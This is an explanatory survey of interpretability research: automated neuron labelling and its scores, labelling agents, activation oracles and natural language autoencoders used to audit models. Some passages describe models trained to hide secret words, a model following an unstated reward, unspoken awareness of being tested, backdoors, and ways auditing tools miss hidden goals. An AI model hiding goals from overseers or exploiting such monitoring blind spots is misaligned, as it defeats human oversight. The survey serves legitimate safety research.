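The label gets half marks because it is right about the heron but wrong about the biplane. "Flying things" would have scored much higher. The second step is a good safeguard against vague labels that sound right, because such labels lead to poor predictions.

Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (0.3%) had labels that scored at least 0.8. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that 5,203 neurons (1.7%) met a lower threshold, with labels that captured more than half of the variation in activations (a correlation above about 0.71).

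More capable explainer models wrote better labels, but even GPT-4's labels scored lower than human contractors' labels. Scores were also lower for neurons in larger subject models and in later layers. The method therefore worked less well on the advanced systems that people most need to explain.

A score could be low because the label is wrong, because GPT-4 predicted badly from a good label, or because the neuron has no short description. We can't tell which from the score alone, so the 1.7% result doesn't show that the other 98.3% of neurons are meaningless.

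### Cheaper scores and trained explainers

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, replaced it with simpler questions in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). In *detection*, a language model reads a label and a whole passage and predicts whether the passage activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, some of the words are highlighted, and the model predicts whether the feature fires on them. A label like "sports articles" could score well on detection but badly on fuzzing if the feature fires only on team names. The group also scored labels by changing a feature's strength and checking whether the effect on the subject model's output made sense, which identified meaningful features that the other scores missed. By these scores,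 sparse autoencoder features were much easier to label than neurons.

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, 2024) trained a small language model specifically to write neuron labels, and used a second model to simulate activations from them. For each neuron, the explainer proposed several labels and the pipeline kept the one with the best score. Transluce labelled every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B this way, and the labels scored about as well as those written by human experts. The explainer is a narrow tool, trained for one task on open models that anyone can run, and it is cheap to run. But whether it can be trusted again depends on whether a good score means a true label.

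### Agents that test their own labels

All these explainers work from a fixed set of passages. If a neuron fires on French slang and the passages all happen to discuss computer problems, the explainer can't determine whether the slang or the topic activates the neuron. A human researcher would test this by writing French slang about cooking and checking whether the neuron still fires.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues at MIT, 2024) introduced MAIA, a language model that describes what neurons in image-recognition networks respond to. It has tools for generating pictures, editing them and measuring a neuron's response. If a neuron fires on photographs of bow ties, MAIA can remove the tie from one picture and add a tie to a dog in another to see whether the response changes. Its descriptions were comparable in quality to those of human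 experts, including on artificial neurons that the researchers had built with known meanings. The results on artificial neurons are more convincing because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applied the idea to sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma-2 models. For each candidate label, an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the subject model and scores the label on seven measures. It then looks at where the label did worst and proposes a better one. If two quite different labels do about equally well, the agent reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

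One feature was first labeled "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but the refined labels all identified informal French as the main trigger. For another feature, no refinement helped. Labels about computer code and about medical research remained nearly tied for first, so the agent reported more than one meaning.

Overall, a refined label ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates are weak evidence by themselves, partly because the agent revises labels to improve the same measures that later decide the winner. Each feature also had one original label and up to four refined ones, and if five equally good labels were ranked at random, a refined one would win 80% of the time. The true figure for chance is hard to work out because the refined labels for a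 feature tend to resemble one another. However, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found that most of the improvement came in the first round or two, when there were fewer refined labels to compare with the original.

Users rarely know which of many thousands of features to examine, so a second agent in the same system searches for relevant ones. It compares activations on two groups of prompts, such as those in Spanish and those in other languages, and lists the features that differ most. A language model then filters the list, keeping between 0.2% and 4% of the features. The remaining features fired significantly more on the intended kind of text for five language families, computer code, mathematics and harmful requests.

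Other systems focus on units with several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides the work among multiple agents. The first agent drafts broad explanations from the passages that activate a neuron most strongly.

### What a good score can hide

The scores mostly measure whether a label predicts *when* a neuron fires. To foresee behaviour, designers also need to know how the neuron affects the model's output.

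*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) ran two tests on the GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL neurons to which OpenAI's method assigned the highest confidence. The first test checked whether each neuron fired on all and only the text that its label described. The second swapped the neuron's activation for its value on different text, to check whether the neuron carried the labelled concept to the output. Even these labels had high error rates in the first test, and the neurons had little or no causal effect in the second. A neuron can fire reliably on the names of years without the model using that neuron to complete a date, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information.

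A label based on when a neuron fires may also omit the neuron's effect completely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that pushes the model towards the word "John", both for a question about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automated description, produced by Transluce's method, does not mention John. Passwords and Gospels seem unrelated to someone who looks only at the inputs.

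In 2025, another group of researchers found a problem with the scores used to evaluate sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random. These models had learned nothing, yet many standard scores were similar to those for trained models. One possible reason is that the text already has plenty of structure. Each word enters the network as its own list of numbers, and a random network may scramble these lists without destroying the differences between them. An autoencoder can then find a feature for "goose", and an explainer can label it correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about geese.

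The researchers did find features in trained models that clearly came from learned computation, but a high average score is not enough to show that a tool has found such features. A tool's makers should run the same procedure on a random network and report how much better the trained one scores, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo.

### When an agent repeats published answers

Some researchers judge labelling agents by asking them to repeat the work of human experts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found serious faults in this approach after building an agent to test it.

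A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out one task inside a model. One well-known task is to finish the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, so the model has to notice that John appears twice. In the small version of GPT-2, human researchers identified 18 *attention heads* that carry out this task. Attention heads are components that move information from one word's position to another, and the researchers sorted these 18 into six groups by role.

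The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the components but not their roles. For each one, it proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments, read the results and tried again. It could see which earlier words an attention head drew on, translate a layer's activation into likely next words, and use *activation patching*, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different sentence to see what changes. It used these tools 6,382 times on circuits from six published analyses. GPT-5 then matched its descriptions to the human ones.

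The agent did fairly well, but a simpler one-shot system did about as well. It gave the same Claude model a fixed batch of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single pass. Designing its own experiments gave the agent no consistent advantage that the scores could detect.

The human answers were an unreliable standard. Experts had described one head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of them. A system that repeated the experts' description would have scored better than one that reported its own experimental results. Some tasks also have few possible answers. One circuit has only two groups, so a random match would be right half the time.

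Memorisation is a more basic problem. All six analyses were public, so a large language model may have read them in training. Haklay and colleagues found evidence that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the results of at least one, and that it could guess others from superficial cues without relying on the experiments. In those cases, a high score is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a new system with no published analysis.

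One proposed test needs no published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping one for the other should make little difference to the model's output. Researchers can then judge the agent's explanations by the model's behaviour instead of an expert's opinion. Such a swap can show that two components are alike, but it doesn't show what either of them does.

### Are neurons readable after all?

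Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) challenges an assumption behind much of this work, that neurons mix too many concepts to interpret until tools separate them. While at OpenAI, Cammarata came up with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

He began by looking again at the pictures for the neuron for cats and cars, and concluded that it detects a V shape, found in both cat faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Earlier researchers, including Cammarata, had tried to describe the neuron by listing objects when they should have described a shape.

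Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures come from what he calls *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron extends from its original meaning into related ones as training continues. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it an arbitrary mixture. He also retrained Inception v1 with an improved design but the same size and training data. He judged at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer to be easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

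He estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two. About 7% of poles have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls these audits preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis.

The contrast with 2023 is dramatic, but the figures measure different things:

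| Source of the estimate | Model | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | The label predicts over half the variation in activation | 1.7% of neurons |
| Cammarata's recount | GPT-2 XL | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% of a sample of 500 |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job | About 90% of poles |

The recount reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* is the most informative comparison because it uses the same model as the original study, GPT-2 XL. The model had not changed since 2023, so the whole rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and an easier standard, though it is unclear how much is due to the standard. Sampling error could move the 70% by only about four percentage points either way. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, accepts that the work is a solid contribution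 but also objects that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends heavily on choices such as whether to count weak activations. Counting them adds related meanings to a neuron. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly on MAGA hats. His tools also mistakenly listed unrelated functions for a neuron about the *Titanic*, because they used only the earlier words and didn't detect that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

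Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK. A loose definition is risky because a person with enough imagination can find a common theme in almost any set of passages, and a theme found afterwards may predict nothing.

Researchers can test whether a description predicts new activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Goodfire's technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, scores neuron descriptions by detection and simulation, and by whether they are good enough for writing new inputs. It also compares neurons with random directions in the activations, a kind of control that is needed because of the results from random networks. Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described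 concisely.

Shone and Dunlap, both affiliated with Anthropic, offer partly independent support. They looked at what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts in different texts. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved had some connection to the fact.

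Even if each neuron is readable, a single prediction may involve many of them. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons they tested for each token, and the model's error rose by just 2.9%. That figure came from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have far more neurons, so the number needed for each token grew about twentyfold, as would the number of labels a person had to read to follow one step of the computation.

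Those labels would also have to be combined. Nanda also objects, Hindustan Times reports, that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but the difficulty is real. Designers could label both neurons accurately and still have no reason to expect the plan.

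## How is a model's internal state put into sentences, and are the sentences true?

Even if every neuron were labelled correctly, designers would still have to work out what thousands of them mean together. An *activation verbaliser* is a language model that avoids this step by taking a whole activation as input and describing it in ordinary sentences, such as "this is a comic poem, and the next line will probably end in *rabbit*". These descriptions are easy to read but much harder to check, because nobody has a correct description of an activation to compare them with.

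### Reading an activation as single words

The simplest way to turn an activation into words needs no second model. At its last layer, a language model scores each word in its vocabulary by multiplying the activation *h* by a stored list of numbers *u* for that word. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

score = u · h, then probability = e^score / (sum of e^score over all words)

The *logit lens*, which nostalgebraist described on the forum LessWrong in 2020, does the same with an activation from an earlier layer. It shows which word the model would rank highest if it stopped there. Suppose the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, that h = (2, 1) at a middle layer, and that the vocabulary contains only "Texas" (2, 0), "Austin" (1, 1) and "Paris" (−1, 1). The scores are 4, 3 and −1, so the probabilities are 73%, 27% and under 1%. If "Austin" comes first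 at the last layer, the model may have identified Texas as an intermediate step.

Activations from similar texts have a lot in common, which can hide the differences of interest. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to use a secret word such as "moon" internally without saying it. To remove the shared part, they subtracted the original model's average activation from the trained copy's average on the same kind of prompt, then applied the lens to the difference. The secret word ranked high when the copies were giving hints about it, but sometimes ranked little better than chance on unrelated requests.

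Anthropic's *Jacobian lens*, from July 2026, is another way to read activations as words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Barez and colleagues list the logit lens as a way to trace a model's predictions from layer to layer, and the Jacobian lens as a way to decode its "computational dispositions".

A list of words leaves out how the words are related. It might contain "even" and "reward" without showing whether the model predicts a reward for even numbers or for avoiding them.

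### Asking questions about an activation

Early methods for producing whole sentences inserted an activation into an ordinary language model and asked the model to describe it. This didn't work well, because the model had never learned to read activations. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on activations from Llama-3.1-8B by asking questions about the text that produced the activations. The methods scored 0.03 and 0.12 out of 1, while an *activation oracle*, a verbaliser trained to answer questions about activations, scored 0.42.

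Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how an oracle works:

1. *Record.* The subject model reads a prompt, and a program saves its activations at one layer for the last ten tokens.
2. *Insert.* The oracle receives a different prompt, which contains ten placeholder tokens and a question. At an early layer, the program adds the saved activations to the oracle's own activations for the placeholders.
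3. *Answer.* The oracle runs as usual from there and writes a reply.

The insertion uses the formula

r′ = r + s · ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

where *h* is the saved activation, *r* is the oracle's own, ‖ ‖ means the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow, and *s* is normally 1. If *h* has length 80 and *r* has length 5, the program shrinks *h* to length 5 before adding it. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the subject model's activation but not its size.

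Researchers train the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. An instruction early in a conversation might tell the subject model to invent a paradox about quantum mechanics. The researchers save the model's activations from a later point, ask the oracle what the assistant is doing, and train it to give the answer that the instruction implies. In other examples, the oracle has to give a yes-or-no judgement or the words around the activation. The researchers hope the oracle will then also answer questions whose answers nobody knows.

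The secret-word models allow a fair test of this hope, because researchers know the word but the subject model never writes it. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on 20 secret words. The oracles' free-text answers were correct 22% to 43% of the time. Without the activations, they could not have scored above 5%, because their prompts would have been identical for all 20 words.

A question can also prompt an oracle to give a false explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) asked their own oracles why a model had answered a request about bypassing electronic locks as it did. One oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers found such fabrications harder to spot than those in unprompted descriptions, because the question gives the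 oracle a cue to build a story around. Simple rewordings of questions also changed the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points.

### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in text without needing a question or a known answer. It consists of two language models. The *verbaliser* turns the activation into a few short paragraphs, and the *reconstructor* turns those paragraphs back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information in the original.

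Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair as follows:

1. *Copy the subject model twice.* The verbaliser is a complete copy. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study, plus a final calculation that outputs an activation.
2. *Warm start.* A fresh copy has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. To get it started, the researchers cut texts off at random points and save the activation for the last token. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be "thinking" about at that point. They then train the verbaliser to write the summary when given the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation when given the summary.
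3. *Reinforcement learning.* For each new activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. The reward for a description is −‖h − ĥ‖², where *h* is the real activation and ĥ the rebuilt one. If one description leads to an error of 0.5 and another to 0.9, training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like the first. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to bring its output closer to the real activation.

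The measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance)

Here the variance is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. If the error is 1.2 and the variance is 4, the FVE is 1 − 1.2/4 = 0.7. A reconstructor that always output the average activation, whatever the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied.

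Nothing in the reward requires readable English. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became gibberish while the FVE went up. The researchers now also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its initial style. They checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing quality still declined steadily during training.

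The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. Designers have to choose which tokens to examine, and they may choose the wrong ones.

### Editing a description to change a rhyme

If a description is about something the model uses, changing the description should make it possible to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit many times.

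The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

They then added a scaled copy of Δ to the model's real activation at the line break. When they scaled Δ up enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled. In a stricter test, they replaced the real activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, which had no effect on Opus 4.6. So the description identified something that influenced the rhyme, but not the whole plan.

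Inserting "mouse" may simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number after instructions that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty. The resulting change to the activation made odd answers much more common, although the edit promoted no particular number. Random changes had less effect. This is better evidence, but the experiment is fragile, because the model's choice depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

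*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) suggests, more cautiously, that the edit may act much like a new instruction telling the model that even numbers are penalised. If so, the experiment shows that the activation affects the model's choice, but not that the activation contains a belief about rewards.

### Do descriptions reveal more than the text?

A verbaliser could do well in many tests by *text inversion*, which means working out the words near the activation and describing those. Designers would learn little from this, since they already have the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared verbalisers with a method that reconstructed the input text from the activation and answered questions from that text. This method did about as well, which suggests that some popular tests measure only how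 much of the input an activation preserves.

A verbaliser can also answer from its own general knowledge. To separate this from the subject model's knowledge, the same study trained subject models on facts that the verbaliser had never encountered. Verbalisers could fail on questions about these facts unless the input text contained the answer.

Text inversion can't fully explain the secret-word results, because the secret word is absent from the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing autoencoders to 12 models that were hiding the words "moon", "ship" or "snow". The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of token positions. That is often enough for a researcher who knows what to look for, but anyone else would have to notice one word recurring among all the other claims.

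An experiment with word analogies gives further evidence that verbalisers really read activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". They subtracted the activation for "man" from the one for "king", then added the one for "woman". The result does not come from any text, so the verbaliser has no text to reconstruct. When the researchers took the activations at the words themselves, the descriptions named the expected fourth word, such as "queen", in 80% to 87% of cases across four models. The descriptions almost never named the word whose activation had been subtracted.

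In analogies where the verbaliser's description of the third word alone (such as "king") never mentioned the fourth ("queen"), its description of the combined activation still did in 77% to 82% of cases. This suggests that association with the third word alone doesn't explain the result. The experiment used single words with familiar relationships, so it is far from showing that a verbaliser can describe a plan.

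### How much do verbalisers invent?

A *confabulation* is a fluent but false claim. In the rhyme experiment, the verbaliser's output quoted lines that were not in the prompt. In another case, the verbaliser received activations from a passage about Korean historical records, and its output falsely stated that the passage named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of a Korean dynasty.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied these errors by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract every checkable claim from a set of descriptions and compare it with the text. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the FVE improved. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, such as supposed quotations. Most false claims were related to the text.

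A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore recommend looking for themes and repeated claims, ignoring isolated details, and treating what remains as a hypothesis to test by another method. This is a sensible defence of the tool and matches how they use it to audit Claude models before release. But repetition is weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and the same verbaliser describes them all, so it can easily repeat a mistake.

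*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that in a smaller experimental system, between 44% and 63% of the verbaliser's claims were true. Probes that read the same activations were right about 80% of the time when set to recover the same share of the true facts. The activations therefore contained information that the verbaliser lost or distorted while writing. Neither using a reconstructor six times as large nor rewarding the verbaliser directly for true claims closed the gap.

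All these checks test claims about the *text*. Designers care more about claims such as "the model suspects a test" or "the model plans to mislead the user", which they can't check by rereading the transcript. A verbaliser is a full language model, so it can add an inference that sounds plausible in context but has no basis in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that probes presumably leave less room for it, because they do only simple arithmetic on the activation.

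### Identifying an activation without describing it

Training rewards a verbaliser for writing descriptions that the reconstructor can use to rebuild the activation. Two papers from October 2026 argue that writing such descriptions is a different skill from writing true ones.

Šekrst and Geld divide a description into a part that *identifies* the activation and a part that *characterises* it by saying what it does. Suppose a description links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The link to those words identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs. The claim about softening bad news characterises it. If that claim adds nothing to the reconstruction, it could be false without lowering the score. If it does affect the reconstruction, the verbaliser is rewarded for moving the rebuilt activation closer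 to the real one, whether or not the claim is true.

They support the argument with results from Anthropic's own study, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more harm on average than deleting false ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor favoured truth. But deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld point out that a measure of truth should treat these two equally false claims alike, while a measure of closeness to the subject would rank the related one higher, which matches the result. They add that if the reward favoured true claims, confabulation should have become rarer during training, and it did not.

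The argument shows that a high FVE is no evidence for the part of a description about what an activation does, but the descriptions could still be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never claimed that FVE was evidence for that part, and they supported each of their case studies with another method.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the distinction on one publicly released autoencoder. It used the reconstructor as a judge, which selects whichever of two descriptions produces a rebuilt activation closer to the real one.

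| Competing descriptions | How often the judge preferred the right one |
|---|---|
| The right description against one from another conversation | 320 out of 320 |
| The right description against a copy with one claim made false | 60.2% (sample of 35) |

Guessing would give 50% in each row. The standard error of the second figure is 6.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 73%, a range that includes chance. A private code between the two models doesn't explain the failure, because the rebuilt activations hardly changed when an unrelated model reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning.

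The experiment's sample was small, and Denamganaï counted the verbaliser's own description as the true one, even though such descriptions often contain mistakes. If the original claim was false, the judge had to choose between two false claims, which would pull its score towards 50%. But the judge could compare each description with the real activation, an advantage no human reader has.

Denamganaï attributes the failure to training, which scores each description against a single activation and does not require it to rule out a false alternative. A description can therefore be almost unique to its activation even if it does not reliably show whether a particular claim in it is true.

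The two papers matter most for claims about a model's thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to validate the claim that Claude sometimes recognises a test without saying so. When they rewrote prompts to be more realistic, the verbaliser tended to report awareness of testing less often. They also pushed the model's activations towards or away from such awareness, and the reports rose or fell as predicted. Šekrst and Geld accept that the verbaliser is detecting something that differs between tests and ordinary use. It could be a belief about being tested or just the prompt looking artificial, and both would respond to these changes in the same way.

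They propose printing the two parts of each description separately, and marking any claim about what an activation does as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. A researcher could test a claim as in the rhyme experiment, by editing it, rebuilding the activation, applying the difference to the subject model, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim implies. If the edit barely changes the rebuilt activation, the FVE doesn't support the claim.

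### Can an oracle tell when it is wrong?

Confabulation would do less harm if verbalisers could signal which answers were doubtful. An oracle's confidence is *calibrated* if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of obtaining a confidence on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The table gives the range across four oracles for three of them:

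| How the researchers obtained the confidence | Right answers | Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the oracle for a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 40–53% |
| Ask the question 20 times and count how often the commonest answer appears | 22–43% | 72–89% |
| Make the oracle score each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 92–96% |

In the last column, 50% means that an oracle's confidence is useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Asking the oracles for a confidence number therefore gave the researchers no useful information. One oracle answered "100" almost every time, and another was more confident, on average, when it was wrong.

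Scoring a list of 20 candidate words worked far better than asking the oracle for a free-text answer. Almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, and many were generic, such as "secret" or "password". When the same oracle had to choose from the list, it picked the right word in a third to a half of these cases, so it had picked up more information than its written answers contained.

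But an auditor looking for an unknown goal doesn't have a list of 20 possibilities that includes the right one, so the remaining option is to ask repeatedly. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that an oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. They then asked each question ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. They accepted an answer for 19.4% of the questions, and 94.3% of those answers were right. For 1,000 questions, an auditor using this method would get about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, with 806 questions unanswered, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong.

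That is a good tradeoff when a false accusation would do serious harm. It is less helpful for avoiding surprises, because the one answer that mattered may be among the 806. Repetition also can't reveal an error the oracle makes every time.

### What an oracle can learn to miss

Bersia and Gaintseva found an error of this kind. It seems reasonable to expect that training an oracle on activations from a particular model would make it an expert on that model. They trained oracles on the secret-word models and compared them with one trained on the original Qwen3-8B. For the models that gave the most cooperative hints, the oracles named the secret word this often:

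- 94% for the oracle trained on the original model
- 71% for oracles trained on models with a *different* secret word
- 35% for oracles trained on models with the *same* secret word

The specialists did worst on the word they had seen most. The gap remained when near misses, such as a closely related word, were allowed, with figures of 99%, 86% and 51%. Probes could still find the word in the specialist oracles' own activations, so the information had reached the oracles but did not appear in their answers.

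A likely reason is that the secret was present in every activation the oracle trained on. It never helped the oracle tell one right answer from another, so the oracle may have learned to ignore it. An oracle could likewise learn to ignore a hidden goal that influenced everything a model did. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, and every oracle did worse on those models.

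An auditor may do better to use a verbaliser trained before the suspicious behaviour appeared. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders still worked on lightly retrained versions of their subject models, and that accuracy dropped noticeably only for the largest model. They also had the verbaliser describe the difference between the old and new models' activations, and recovered the secret word from most of the models that were hiding one. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the retrained model didn't have to write anything.

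Some information may be impossible for any verbaliser to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A model may be unable to describe its own trigger even when other tools can detect it, and a verbaliser copied from that model could have the same limitation.

### Training verbalisers to invent less

Bauer and colleagues trace part of the problem to the questions researchers use to train oracles. Many of the older questions asked about details of a complicated prompt that the activations probably didn't contain. An oracle trained on such questions learns to guess, or to give answers too vague to be wrong. For their new questions, the researchers split a model's chain of thought in two. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first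 half, but might be answerable from its activations.

They also released AObench, a set of tests designed so that text inversion alone should not produce a high score. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance, the old training method scored 0.244. The new questions alone raised this to 0.310. Adding activations from several layers, text written by the subject model itself and a stronger insertion raised it to 0.435. The new questions at first made the oracle appear to invent more details, because errors are easier to detect in specific answers than in vague ones. With the other changes, its score for avoiding invented details then rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

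Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal, say that the oracles still frequently invent details, and note that reading the chain of thought often leads to the same conclusion. They expect oracles to be most useful where a model does much of its reasoning without writing it down. More models will do this if chains of thought continue to become less informative, as OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra.

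In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues tried a different remedy, called AVPO. Its verbaliser is given no question and only tries to reconstruct the original text from the activation. A separate language model then answers questions using that reconstruction. If an answer is wrong, a person can read the reconstruction to see whether the mistake was already there.

AVPO samples eight reconstructions of each text and scores them on whether they preserve the main idea, whether they preserve a particular detail, and how well their names and numbers match the original. It then trains the verbaliser to prefer the high-scoring versions. Compared with the best earlier method, AVPO improved answers about the main idea by up to 17.1 percentage points and answers about details by up to 9.3. It also invented patients' names far less often in tests on medical summaries. But the writing became more repetitive.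 In one of the best versions, the share of heavily repetitive outputs rose from 1.5% to 36.6%.

AVPO can reduce invented names and dates because they can be checked against the original text. No text can show whether a claim about what the model intends is wrong, so AVPO does not train the verbaliser to get such claims right.

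## Can a weaker tool be trusted to explain a stronger model?

Nobody can check a verbaliser's claims about what a model intends by rereading the text, so anyone who relies on those claims has to trust the verbaliser. The original hope was for an explainer much simpler than the model it explains. There are reasonable arguments for and against such a tool being able to explain the model.

Supporters can point out that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. A white-box tool also reads the subject model's activations, which the model can't easily tailor to a reader. And engineers can test a tool with one job far more thoroughly than a general-purpose system.

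Sceptics can reply that a weak tool may lack the concepts the stronger model uses. A tool strong enough to have those concepts probably came from a similar training process, so it may share the model's flaws. Trusting the explainer also seems to move the problem back a step, because somebody now has to show that the explainer is right.

### Is checking really easier?

The sudoku comparison works for claims that an experiment can settle. Suppose the explanation is that a model answered "Austin" because it had first identified Texas. A researcher can replace the part of the activation that represents Texas with one for California and see whether the answer changes to "Sacramento". This doesn't require the researcher or the tool to be more capable than the model. The comparison fails for a claim like "the model is humouring the user" unless someone can devise an experiment to test it.

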